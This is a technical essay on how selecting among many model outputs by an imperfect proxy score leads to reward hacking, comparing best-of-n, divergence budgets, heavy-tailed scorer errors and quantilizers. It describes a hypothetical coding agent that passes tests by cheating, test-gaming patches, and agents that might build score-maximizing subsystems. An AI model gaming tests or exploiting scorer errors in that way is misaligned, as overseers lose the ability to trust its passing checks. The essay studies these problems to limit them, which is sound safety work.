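A retry loop stops at the first program that passes, so a later candidate can't replace a good earlier one, and the number of tasks solved correctly never falls as the system makes more attempts. But the number of wrong programs that pass also grows, so the right time to stop depends on how much harm a wrong program does.

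Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each set's original tests as the check and counted a program as correct only if it also passed an extended version with many more tests. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from models of varying strength.

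Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. This limits how much retrying can help. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, its accuracy can't exceed 80% however often it retries, so a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on a single attempt will always beat it. Several of the models tested could not match one attempt by GPT-4o with any number of attempts. Most of the effect came from problems whose original tests were poor.

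Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, charged a penalty for each wrong program that passed, and counted giving no answer as 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computation was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

The share of accepted programs that are wrong rises with the number of attempts because the easy problems are solved early. Suppose the invented agent from the previous section, which passes by cheating in 0.5% of attempts on every task, is given equal numbers of easy tasks, where half of its attempts pass, and hard tasks, where 1% do. Cheats make up 2% of the patches accepted on the first attempt. By the sixth attempt, the agent has finished nearly all the easy tasks, and cheats make up 19.5% of the newly accepted patches. On the seventh, they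 make up 27.8%. If a bad patch does four times as much harm as a good one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while fewer than 20% of the patches it would add are bad, so the operator should stop after six.

The best limit on attempts varied widely between models. The share of wrong programs climbed steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, whose best limit was much higher at low penalties. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They used tests written by people, whereas a coding agent often has to write its own, and they did not try agents that work in a large repository. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the mechanism carries over better than the numbers, which an operator would have to measure again.

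### Robots choosing among actions

Robots can sample, score and select actions in the same way. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, used only simulated experiments to study π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. The model proposed a number of short action sequences, and a verifier simulated each one five control steps ahead and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence for five steps, then the cycle repeated.

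The tasks came from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark in which the robot must grasp and move objects while following rules such as avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands. Khattar and colleagues used 20 instructions at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 60 cases, and ran each case ten times with 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 75 candidates.

They introduced errors only into the verifier's simulation. In one version, they added random noise to the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The robot always moved in the unaltered simulator, so they could compare the score that led to each choice with its true score there. The results over all 60 cases were as follows.

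| Verifier | Candidates | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noise in object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Average of the three faulty verifiers | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Across the whole benchmark, drawing 75 candidates did slightly better than drawing one, even with a faulty verifier. The robot kept about half of the gain in safe completion and only about a fifth of the reduction in violations that it would have had without the faults.

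The declines appear in particular groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks involving human safety, with the verifier's arm responding too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues say they chose these groups after seeing the results, because they show the effect. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so safe completions fell from 41 to 35, a drop of about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce in one of many groups. The pattern held with 18 runs per case instead of ten, where safe completion fell from 77% to 64%. But the average predicted score also fell between 30 and 75 candidates in this group, so this isn't a clean case of the proxy rising while true quality drops.

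In a group of the easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks, with noise in the object positions, the predicted score of the chosen actions rose from 0.182 to 0.202 between 30 and 75 candidates, while their accurate score fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217. Safe completion fell from 32% to 20%. Some single tasks showed larger changes. For example, completion of a drink-can handover fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75, but each figure comes from only ten runs. Other groups showed no trend. Under the same position noise, the hardest human-safety tasks went from 56% to 48% and back to 56%.

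An unsafe action can be chosen because the verifier predicts the violation but gives the action enough credit for progress to outweigh it, or because the verifier predicts no violation. To isolate these missed violations, Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions from 40 of the cases and applied a strict rule that discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and chose the one with the most progress from the rest. Under position noise, this rule picked an unsafe action in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. With the original scoring, missed violations also rose with the number of candidates under the other two faults, from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly.

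No filter that relies on the verifier's own predictions can catch these actions, because the verifier has already rated them safe. With 5 candidates, the strict rule found nothing it considered safe at 268 decisions, and the count of 95 unsafe choices leaves those decisions out. With 75 candidates it always found something, so some of the increase from 95 to 161 probably comes from difficult decisions missing from the first count. The increase is also far below the fifteenfold growth that the limit from the previous section would allow between 5 and 75 candidates.

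One of two remedies that Khattar and colleagues tried at 75 candidates was to pick a candidate at random, with odds favouring higher scores. With the best setting for each fault, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly, and violations fell in both cases. Under position noise, safe completion rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No single setting was best for every fault, and each was the best of four tried on the same 60 cases, so the winner's curse applies to these results as well.

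The other remedy was to recalibrate the verifier by changing how much weight it gives to safety and to progress. The researchers fitted new weights to saved decisions with known accurate scores, and compared the results with a soft choice using the original weights. In the human-safety group, which had shown the decline, the recalibrated verifier completed 43 of 50 runs safely at 75 candidates, against 34 with the original weights, and runs with violations fell from six to two.

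The wider results were mixed. For the arm that responded too strongly, weights fitted on three cases raised safe completion on the other 57 only from 52.3% to 53.9%. For the arm that responded too weakly, the same procedure lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. Under position noise, safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%, even though the weights were fitted and tested on the same cases. The fitting procedure had set the safety weight to zero in that test.

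## What a divergence budget limits, and which divergence to use

A divergence budget, unlike a cap on the sample count, also applies when developers raise a model's scores by training it or steering it word by word as it writes. Most budgets use the KL divergence.

### The best policy under a KL limit

Suppose operators allow a KL divergence of at most B nats and want the highest average proxy score. As Mroueh shows, the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by the exponential of its score:

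P*(x) = P(x) × e^(r(x)/λ) / Z.

P(x) is the reference probability of output x, r(x) is its proxy score, and Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The *temperature* λ sets how strongly the policy favours high scores, and operators lower it until the divergence reaches B. The exponential appears because KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio. At the optimum, any small shift of probability between outputs must change the expected score by λ times the change in divergence, so the logarithm of the ratio rises linearly with the score.

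For the four patches from the first section, a temperature of 0.3 gives density ratios of 0.30, 0.82, 1.60 and 3.12. The test-gaming patch, D, rises from 10% to 31% of outputs, and the divergence is 0.31 nats.

A language model has far too many possible outputs for this calculation. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Khalaf and colleagues note that drawing even the next token from P* would require summing over every possible continuation of the text, the number of which grows exponentially with length. One can instead draw whole outputs from the reference policy and accept each with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. This samples from P* exactly if the highest possible score is known, but it can take around e^(R/λ) draws, where R is the range of the scores. With scores between 0 and 1 and a temperature λ of 0.1, that is about 22,000 draws for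 one answer.

### Soft best-of-n

Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, approximate P* with a fixed number of draws. The system draws and scores n candidates, then picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(r/λ), where λ is the temperature. If the four candidates are one of each patch, a temperature of 0.3 gives them chances of about 5%, 14%, 27% and 53%. At a very high temperature all candidates are equally likely, which amounts to sampling from the reference policy. As the temperature approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n.

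At a fixed temperature λ, the sampler's distribution approaches P* as the number of candidates n grows, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of P* from the sampler's distribution is at most ε whenever λ is at least 1/ln(1 + 4nε). This guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 nats at temperatures of 0.50 or higher with 16 candidates, and 0.17 or higher with 1,000. Lower temperatures need many more candidates because P* then puts most of its weight on outputs that a small sample seldom contains.

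The temperature also limits the strength of the optimization regardless of how much computation the system uses. With scores between 0 and 1 and a temperature of λ, no output's probability can rise by more than a factor of e^(1/λ), even if the system draws a million candidates. At a temperature of 0.5, that factor is 7.4. Under best-of-n, the limit is n, so every extra candidate loosens it.

Khalaf and colleagues used soft best-of-n in the experiment where a softer rule beat best-of-n by about 10%. The robots that picked at random with odds favouring higher scores used a similar rule. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, also report less overoptimization with soft best-of-n, especially when the proxy score is poor. The drawback is that operators must set two numbers, n and λ.

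### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues propose a method with one setting, μ. The system picks a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, draws that many candidates and returns the highest-scoring. (The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events, such as calls arriving at a switchboard in an hour.) Averaging the best-of-n density over these random counts gives a density at percentile u of

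(μu + 1) × e^(μ(u − 1)).

This is close to an exponential curve, which is the shape of P* when the score is the percentile. Khalaf and colleagues find that Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum for the same average percentile. The table below compares settings with an average percentile of 0.80.

| Method | Setting | KL (nats) | Highest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
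| Best-of-n | 4 candidates | 0.636 | 4.00 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 3.67 (4.67 candidates on average) | 0.618 | 4.67 |
| Exact optimum, P* | λ = 0.21 | 0.617 | 4.84 |

Best-of-4 was already within 0.02 nats of the optimum, so the main advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that operators can adjust μ continuously. The two methods with lower KL also have higher density ratios at the very top of the scorer's ranking, where scoring errors do the most harm. With the toy scorer, which is wrong about its top 5%, average true quality under Best-of-Poisson peaks at 0.705, compared with 0.719 for best-of-6. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiment with a built-in flaw, true quality under Best-of-Poisson also rose and then collapsed. "Optimal" here refers only to the tradeoff between proxy score and KL divergence.

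### What each divergence permits for a rare bad output

Suppose the reference policy produces some disastrous kind of output once in a million draws, and the operators set a KL budget of 2 nats. Sorting outputs into "disastrous" and "other" cannot increase the divergence, so if the new policy produces disasters with probability a, then

a × ln(a / 0.000001) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a) / 0.999999) ≤ 2.

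The largest a that satisfies this is about 18%. A policy reaches it by making every disastrous output about 180,000 times as likely and every other output 18% less likely.

Best-of-19 also has a KL divergence of about 2 nats, but its ratio is capped at 19, so it returns a disaster at most 19 times in a million. The other policy is more than 9,000 times as likely to return one.

Other divergences penalize large ratios more heavily. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average, over the reference policy's outputs, of the squared difference between the density ratio and 1. *Rényi divergences* are a family indexed by an order α. They approach the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios, and at infinite order only the largest ratio counts. Mroueh gives upper bounds on each of these divergences for best-of-n. Each budget in the table below is the corresponding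 bound for best-of-19, and the last column shows how far any policy within that budget could raise the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster.

| Type of budget | Budget | Highest possible chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 2.0 nats | 18% |
| Chi-squared | 8.8 | 0.3% |
| Rényi, order 10 | 2.7 nats | 0.0045% |
| Ratio cap | 19 | 0.0019% |

The budgets also respond differently when the disaster becomes rarer. If the reference policy produces it once in a billion draws, the ratio cap's limit falls a thousandfold and the chi-squared limit falls about thirtyfold, to 0.009%, but the KL limit falls only from 18% to 11%. Safety training that makes a behavior a thousand times rarer therefore strengthens a KL budget's guarantee very little.

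The KL-optimal policy reaches the 18% worst case only if the scorer strongly favours the disaster. Suppose ordinary scores follow a normal distribution, and the disastrous output scores s standard deviations above the mean. With a budget of 2 nats, the KL-optimal policy produces it 0.3% of the time if s is 5, 5% if s is 7 and 12% if s is 10. As s increases further, the figure approaches 18%. Best-of-19 produces it less than 19 times in a million, whatever its score.

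The weakness of a KL budget therefore matters most when a method can raise an output's probability directly, as training does, and when the scorer can give a rare output an extreme score. A short sampling run almost never produces a one-in-a-million output, but a training run that draws millions of outputs probably will, and can then reinforce that output until it is common.

### When the scorer's errors have a heavy tail

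The extreme case is a scorer whose errors have no practical upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value rises. The paper proves that when the score is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

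The proof shows how to construct such a policy: choose a high threshold t and raise the chance of scoring above t to c/t, where c is the desired gain. Because those outputs score more than t, the average rises by about c or more. For example, if c is 10 and the reference policy has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t, the new policy has a 10/t chance.

| Threshold | Chance under the reference policy | New chance | KL cost (nats) |
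|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

The gain stays at 10 or more while the divergence falls towards zero. If the tail were exponential, with a chance e^(−t) of exceeding t, the divergence would be about 10 nats at either threshold.

A policy this close to the reference policy also has almost the same average quality, provided that true quality has a light tail. The proxy score can therefore grow without limit while the outputs get no better. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will always produce such a policy, since these are only one family of high-scoring policies and the result depends on how training proceeds. But they think that a fixed KL cap, or a penalty that developers adjust to hit a KL target, is likely to lead to the same failure. Once the average score is high, a model can raise it further by making its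 rare exploits more extreme, which adds little divergence if the model also gives up some quality elsewhere.

Selecting outputs by score has a similar problem. If the score's errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the selected outputs returns toward the reference policy's average as the score threshold rises. This happens because almost every extreme score comes from a huge error. If the errors are light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold keeps improving the outputs.

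Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, and is zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come from outputs of ordinary quality with large errors. The paper gives the limiting quality as zero, the overall average. The limit is actually 1, because the better outputs in the middle band need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score, but quality stops improving in either case.

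Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. One, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 30,000 random strings of tokens. The other, Starling 7B-alpha, scored the same number of random strings and 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. A search for strings that Starling overrated found one scoring 2.24, against an average of 0.33. That string was so unlikely that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, while raising its average score by only about 0.02.

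This is mildly reassuring, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and the two reward models are small and old. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect the cause was errors that depended on quality, though they can't rule out heavier tails in those reward models.

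Bounding the scores prevents very small changes in the policy from bringing large rewards. If scores lie between 0 and 1, for example, moving 1% of the probability to an exploit can raise the average score by at most 0.01. Reward models don't have such a limit by default. Mroueh notes that most produce their score with a final linear layer, which can output any number. Operators can clip the score or replace it with its percentile, which always lies between 0 and 1.

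The limit must apply to each output's score. Kwa and colleagues warn that if only the average score is squashed into a fixed range, training will still favor bringing the divergence back to zero, which also removes any gain in quality. Clipping can also discard real information. A stock-trading agent with clipped profits would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one. A bounded score can still rank bad outputs first, as the toy scorer does.

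### A chi-squared penalty

Changing the divergence is another remedy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, developed it for training, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* adapts it to run time under the name Inference-Time Pessimism. The method aims for the policy that maximises the average score minus β times half the chi-squared divergence. In that policy, the density ratio rises in a straight line above a threshold:

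ratio = (score − threshold) / β, or zero if the score is below the threshold.

The system approximates this policy in the following steps.

1. It draws N candidates, scores them and finds the threshold that makes the average ratio equal to 1.
2. It draws a second batch and goes through it one candidate at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its ratio.
3. It returns the first candidate that it accepts. If it rejects them all, it returns one more draw from the reference policy.

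For the four patches, setting β to 0.3 gives a threshold of 0.16 and ratios of 0.13, 1.13, 1.80 and 2.47. The average proxy score is 0.65, the same as under the exponential rule with a temperature of 0.3. But patch D makes up 25% of outputs instead of 31%, and average true quality is 0.49 instead of 0.44. The example favors the gentler rule because the patch with the highest proxy score is also the worst.

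A chi-squared budget limits the average size of the scorer's error on selected outputs to its root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs times the square root of one plus the budget. Suppose a scorer is perfect except that it overrates a one-in-a-million output by 100 points, so its root-mean-square error is 0.1. With a chi-squared budget of 8.8, the average error on selected outputs can't exceed about 0.31. A KL budget of 2 nats would let the policy return the overrated output 18% of the time, for an average error of 18.

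Best-of-n also satisfies a chi-squared budget, since its divergence is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Its weakness is that n sets both how widely the system searches and how exposed it is to the scorer's errors. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that if the scorer's root-mean-square error is ε, best-of-n can fall short of a good policy by an amount proportional to ε^(2/3) even with the ideal n, while the shortfall for Inference-Time Pessimism with the ideal β is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.01, the two shortfalls are 0.046 and 0.01, before constants that depend on the task. With β fixed, drawing more candidates in Inference-Time Pessimism can lower quality, but not below a guaranteed level.

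Sampling from the linear rule also takes fewer draws, roughly R/β times a logarithmic factor, whereas the exponential rule can need e^(R/β).

The experiments used small open models and four reward models, with up to 8,192 candidates per question. The table below gives the change in accuracy relative to the reference policy for Mistral-7B on the GSM8K maths problems, with the reward models ordered from smallest to largest.

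| Reward model | Inference-Time Pessimism | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4.2% | −12.1% |
| Gemma-RM | +25.4% | +22.5% |
| Llama-RM | +57.3% | +58.3% |
| Armo-RM | +53.2% | +63.7% |

The standard errors are about 2 percentage points. The chi-squared penalty prevented a loss with the weakest scorer but gave up about ten points with the largest one. The comparison favours the penalty because the researchers tuned β for each case but not n. They report that the two methods performed about the same when n was also tuned. They expected this on questions with right and wrong answers, where a good policy only needs to spread its probability evenly over the correct ones, and best-of-n is close to the best possible.

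### Setting the caution for each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between the exponential and linear rules separately for each prompt. They use a family of divergences, named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis, with an order α that runs from 1 (KL) to 2 (chi-squared). Each candidate's odds are proportional to

[1 + (α − 1) × r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)).

At a temperature of 0.1, a candidate with a score of 1 has about 22,000 times the odds of a candidate with a score of 0 when α is close to 1. This ratio falls to 36 when α is 1.5 and to 11 when α is 2.

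The system sets α from the scores of the N candidates it has drawn. It scales the scores so that the maximum possible is 1, takes the top √N and measures how close they come to 1 compared with the next score down. This measure, κ, is a version of the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values. If the top four of 16 candidates for one prompt are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 short of the maximum, and the fifth is 0.20 short, κ is the average of ln(0.20/0.01), ln(0.20/0.02), ln(0.20/0.05) and ln(0.20/0.10), which is 1.84. If the shortfalls for another prompt are 0.40, 0.42, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.50, κ is 0.14. The system sets α to 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a fixed reference value. If κ₀ is 0.5, α is 1.79 for the first prompt and 1.21 for the second, so the system is more cautious on the first.

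If many candidates already score near the maximum, favouring the very highest gains little and risks exploiting the scorer's errors. If high scores are rare, a strong preference for them is more useful. Hsu and colleagues derive this from upper bounds on how much quality each rule could lose, and a rule with a smaller bound does not always lose less.

They tested up to 1,024 candidates per prompt on maths problems, multiple-choice questions and open-ended requests. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n improved and then got worse, while the linear rule levelled off early. Best-of-Tails generally reached higher quality than the linear rule without declining later. They acknowledge that the tail estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and that the formula for α is a heuristic.

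Their linear rule also lacks the threshold that Inference-Time Pessimism recalculates for each prompt. Without it, a candidate scoring 0.9 can never be more than 1.8 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5, however low the temperature. A threshold of 0.5 would rule out the weaker candidate entirely. The early levelling-off may therefore come partly from the simplified formula.

"Heavy tail" means something different in each of these works, so the advice on heavy tails is easy to misread. Kwa and colleagues use it to mean that the probability of extremely high scores, or extremely large errors, falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Hsu and colleagues work with scores that can't exceed 1, and they call a tail heavy when many candidates score close to 1. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* uses the term for the policy after selection, where a heavy tail is a sign of caution because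 the linear rule leaves more probability on outputs below the top.

These definitions can lead to opposite decisions about the same scorer. A scorer that gives nearly every output a low mark and, very rarely, an enormous one is dangerous by Kwa and colleagues' definition. But until an enormous mark appears in the sample, Best-of-Tails finds no candidates near the maximum, classifies the tail as light and moves towards the exponential rule, which gives such a mark the most weight when it does appear.

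## Choosing at random from the top fraction: quantilizers

Best-of-n reaches its ratio cap only at the very top of the scorer's ranking. With ten candidates, the highest-scoring output becomes ten times as likely, but an output at the 90th percentile becomes only 3.9 times as likely. An operator who accepts a ratio of ten for any output could instead make every output in the top tenth ten times as likely and never return the rest. This kind of rule is called a *quantilizer*.

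Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers. Her earliest post on the subject is from September 2015, according to the *Quantilization* index page on the LessWrong forum, and she presented a paper at a workshop in 2016. A q-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy score and draws at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative odds that the reference policy gave them. Its density ratio to the reference policy is 1/q inside that fraction and zero outside it, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is ln(1/q). Setting q to 1 gives the reference policy, and as q shrinks the rule approaches always returning the highest-scoring output.

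For the four patches from the first section, with q = 1/2, the top half of the probability consists of patch D (10%), patch C (20%) and 20 of patch B's 30 percentage points. Doubling these gives D a 20% chance of being picked and C and B 40% each, and patch A is never picked. Average true quality is 0.54, against 0.47 for best-of-2, although the two rules pick the test-gaming patch D almost equally often.

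Taylor was thinking of far more capable agents than today's patch writers. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. She suggested a reference policy that weights actions by how likely a human would be to take them.

### The bound on hidden costs

Suppose every output x has a cost c(x) that the proxy score ignores, and that no cost is negative. Let C be the average cost under the reference policy P. The quantilizer Q never raises an output's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, so its average cost is

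Σ Q(x) × c(x) ≤ Σ (P(x)/q) × c(x) = C/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most ten times as much harm on average as the reference policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much. This holds even if the operators don't know which outputs are harmful, or why. If one in 10,000 of the reference policy's coding attempts wipes a database worth $1 million, that policy loses $100 per task on average, and a 0.1-quantilizer loses at most $1,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely to be sound, whereas optimizing as hard as possible might leave only bad apples to choose from.

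The scorer's mistakes can also count as a cost. Let c(x) be the amount by which the proxy score overstates true quality, or zero where it doesn't. The average true quality of the quantilizer's choices is then at least their average proxy score minus 1/q times the average overstatement on ordinary outputs. In the toy case the overstatement averages 0.025, because the scorer is correct on 95% of outputs. With q = 1/5, the average percentile chosen is 0.90, so the average true quality is at least 0.90 − 5 × 0.025 = 0.775. The quantilizer's average true quality is exactly 0.775, because all of the scorer's errors lie in its top fifth.

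The bound can fail if costs can be negative. Suppose half of the reference policy's outputs have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100. The average cost is zero, so the bound, which is 1/q times that average, is also zero. But if the harmful half scores higher, a 0.5-quantilizer does 100 points of harm every time. Counting only the harms restores the bound, but they average 50, so the bound is 100 and still allows this outcome. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

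A system told to reach a good-enough score might do so by building another system that maximizes the score. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if the reference policy rarely delegates in that way. *Embedded Agency* is less confident, since a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep the rule when it modifies itself or builds other agents. The ratio cap partly settles this disagreement. If the reference policy is a coding agent that launches an unrestricted search script in one task out of 100,000, a 0.1-quantilizer does so in at most one out of 10,000. But the cap gives no protection if the agent writes such scripts routinely, for example to tune parameters.

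### Why no other rule guarantees more

Suppose the operators know only that costs are never negative and average at most C under the reference policy P. Let t be the largest density ratio S(x)/P(x) of another policy S, reached at output x*. For all the operators know, the entire cost could fall on x*, with c(x*) = C/P(x*). The average cost of S would then be S(x*) × C/P(x*) = t × C. A policy's worst-case average cost is therefore its largest density ratio times C, regardless of its density ratios at other outputs.

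Among policies that keep the worst case at or below M × C, the quantilizer with q = 1/M has the highest average score. These policies must keep every density ratio at or below M. The quantilizer gives the top-scoring output M times its reference probability, then does the same for the next one, and continues until the probability runs out. By then it has included outputs that make up a fraction 1/M of the reference policy's probability. Any other policy within the limit could raise its score by moving probability from a lower-scoring output to a higher-scoring one that is still below its limit.

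A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, because developers already use a KL penalty in training to keep a policy close to a safe one.

*When to use quantilization*, a post by Oxford researcher Ryan Carey, discusses systems that choose the single output with the best weighted sum of score and log-probability under the reference policy. The log-probability term favors imitation, but the system still puts all its probability on one output. If the reference policy would have written that output once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, the density ratio is 10⁵⁰, and the worst-case harm has no useful limit. The KL-optimal policy of the previous section avoids this extreme because it spreads its probability over many outputs.

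An operator who knows where the scorer fails can do better. In the toy case, where the scorer fails on its top 5%, the operator could draw from between the 75th and 95th percentiles, which raises average quality from 0.775 to 0.85 and keeps the same ratio cap of five.

### Drawing N candidates and keeping the top N/M

LessWrong calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a design that anyone could build. That is fair if the reference policy is "whatever a human might do", which nobody can sample at will. When the reference policy is a language model, the procedure is short:

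1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Keep the N/M with the highest scores, rounding up and breaking ties at random.
3. Return one of those at random.

Sriraman and Block prove that the ratio cap holds exactly for every N. If k candidates are kept, the chance of returning a given output x is the expected number of copies of x among them, divided by k. This is at most the expected number of copies among all N candidates divided by k, which is N × P(x)/k. Since k is at least N/M, the chance is at most M × P(x). Like the limit on best-of-n, the cap holds for any scorer.

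In this procedure, N controls how much the system searches and M controls how strongly it optimizes, whereas best-of-n uses a single number for both. The next table shows the toy case with M fixed at 5.

| Candidates drawn (N) | Candidates kept | True quality, quantilizer | True quality, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.716 | 0.716 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.740 | 0.693 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.756 | 0.580 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.771 | 0.187 |
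| 1,000 | 200 | 0.775 | 0.019 |

With five candidates, the quantilizer and best-of-N are identical, because the top fifth is a single candidate. Adding more candidates improves the quantilizer's estimate of where the top fifth begins, but makes best-of-N more likely to choose from the flawed slice.

The average percentile chosen is 1 − (k + 1)/(2(N + 1)), which does not rise steadily with N because k is rounded up to a whole number. With M = 10, the average is 0.909 for ten candidates, falls to 0.875 for eleven because the system now keeps two, and is 0.929 for twenty. Operators should therefore make N a multiple of M.

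Sriraman and Block also state, too optimistically, that the procedure's output distribution is within 1/N of the exact quantilizer's in total variation, which is the share of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With N = 100 and M = 10, the procedure returns an output from below the true top tenth about 12% of the time, while the stated bound allows at most 1%. Their main guarantee relies only on the gap in average percentile, which does shrink in proportion to 1/N.

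Soft best-of-n also spreads its choice over several high scorers, but its odds depend on how large the scores are. If one of 16 candidates gets an extremely high score, soft best-of-n returns it almost every time. A quantilizer with M = 4 keeps the top four candidates and picks one at random, so it returns that candidate a quarter of the time, however high its score. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* compares this to pass/fail grading, where points above the pass mark earn nothing extra.

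### Comparison with best-of-n

Which rule looks better depends on what the operators hold fixed.

| Rule | Ratio cap | KL (nats) | Mean percentile | True quality in the toy case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Quantilizer, M = 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Quantilizer, M = 4.07 | 4.07 | 1.40 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Best-of-19 | 19 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

For the same ratio cap, the quantilizer chooses higher percentiles on average. To match a quantilizer with a cap of M, best-of-n needs a cap of 2M − 1, nearly twice as large. For the same KL divergence, best-of-n has the higher average percentile (for example, 0.91 against 0.88) because it is nearly KL-optimal. An operator who mainly fears a rare disaster that the scorer might overrate should care about the ratio cap, which favors the quantilizer.

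A quantilizer can still be set too high. In the toy case, true quality rises from 0.475 at M = 1 to a peak of 0.776 near M = 4.5, then falls to 0.70 at M = 10 and back to 0.475 at M = 20. The peak is higher than that of best-of-n (0.719), but the fall is steeper. At M = 10 the quantilizer draws half of its outputs from the flawed top 5%, while best-of-10 draws 40% from there. Best-of-n does better at settings of 11 and above. *Embedded Agency* warns that turning up a quantilizer can seem to improve performance until it fails, possibly suddenly.

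### Guarantees for the win rate

Sriraman and Block arrive at the quantilizer by asking how to stop best-of-n from getting worse as the number of candidates grows. They define a policy's *excess mass* as the total amount by which its output probabilities exceed a cap, set for each output at M times its reference probability. Their rule, a regularized form of best-of-n, maximizes the average proxy score minus the excess mass times the highest possible score. Moving a share p of the probability above the cap adds p times the highest possible score to the penalty and at most that much to the average proxy score, so it never improves the objective. The best policy therefore stays within the cap, which makes it the quantilizer with q = 1/M.

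Their reference list includes neither Taylor nor Carey. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch had already rediscovered the rule in 2017 for planning with a learned model of the world.

The guarantee concerns the win rate against the reference policy. Let ε be the scorer's rate of disagreement with the true ranking, as before, and pick any target policy that the developers would like to match. Up to a constant factor, the quantilizer's win rate falls short of the target's by at most

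(target's excess mass above M) + M × ε + 1/N.

The excess mass is the part of the target that a policy within the cap cannot imitate, M × ε is the loss from the scorer's errors, and 1/N is the loss from using a finite sample. Only the 1/N term depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows. In the corresponding bound for best-of-n, the error term is N × ε × ln(1/ε), so the guarantee weakens as N grows.

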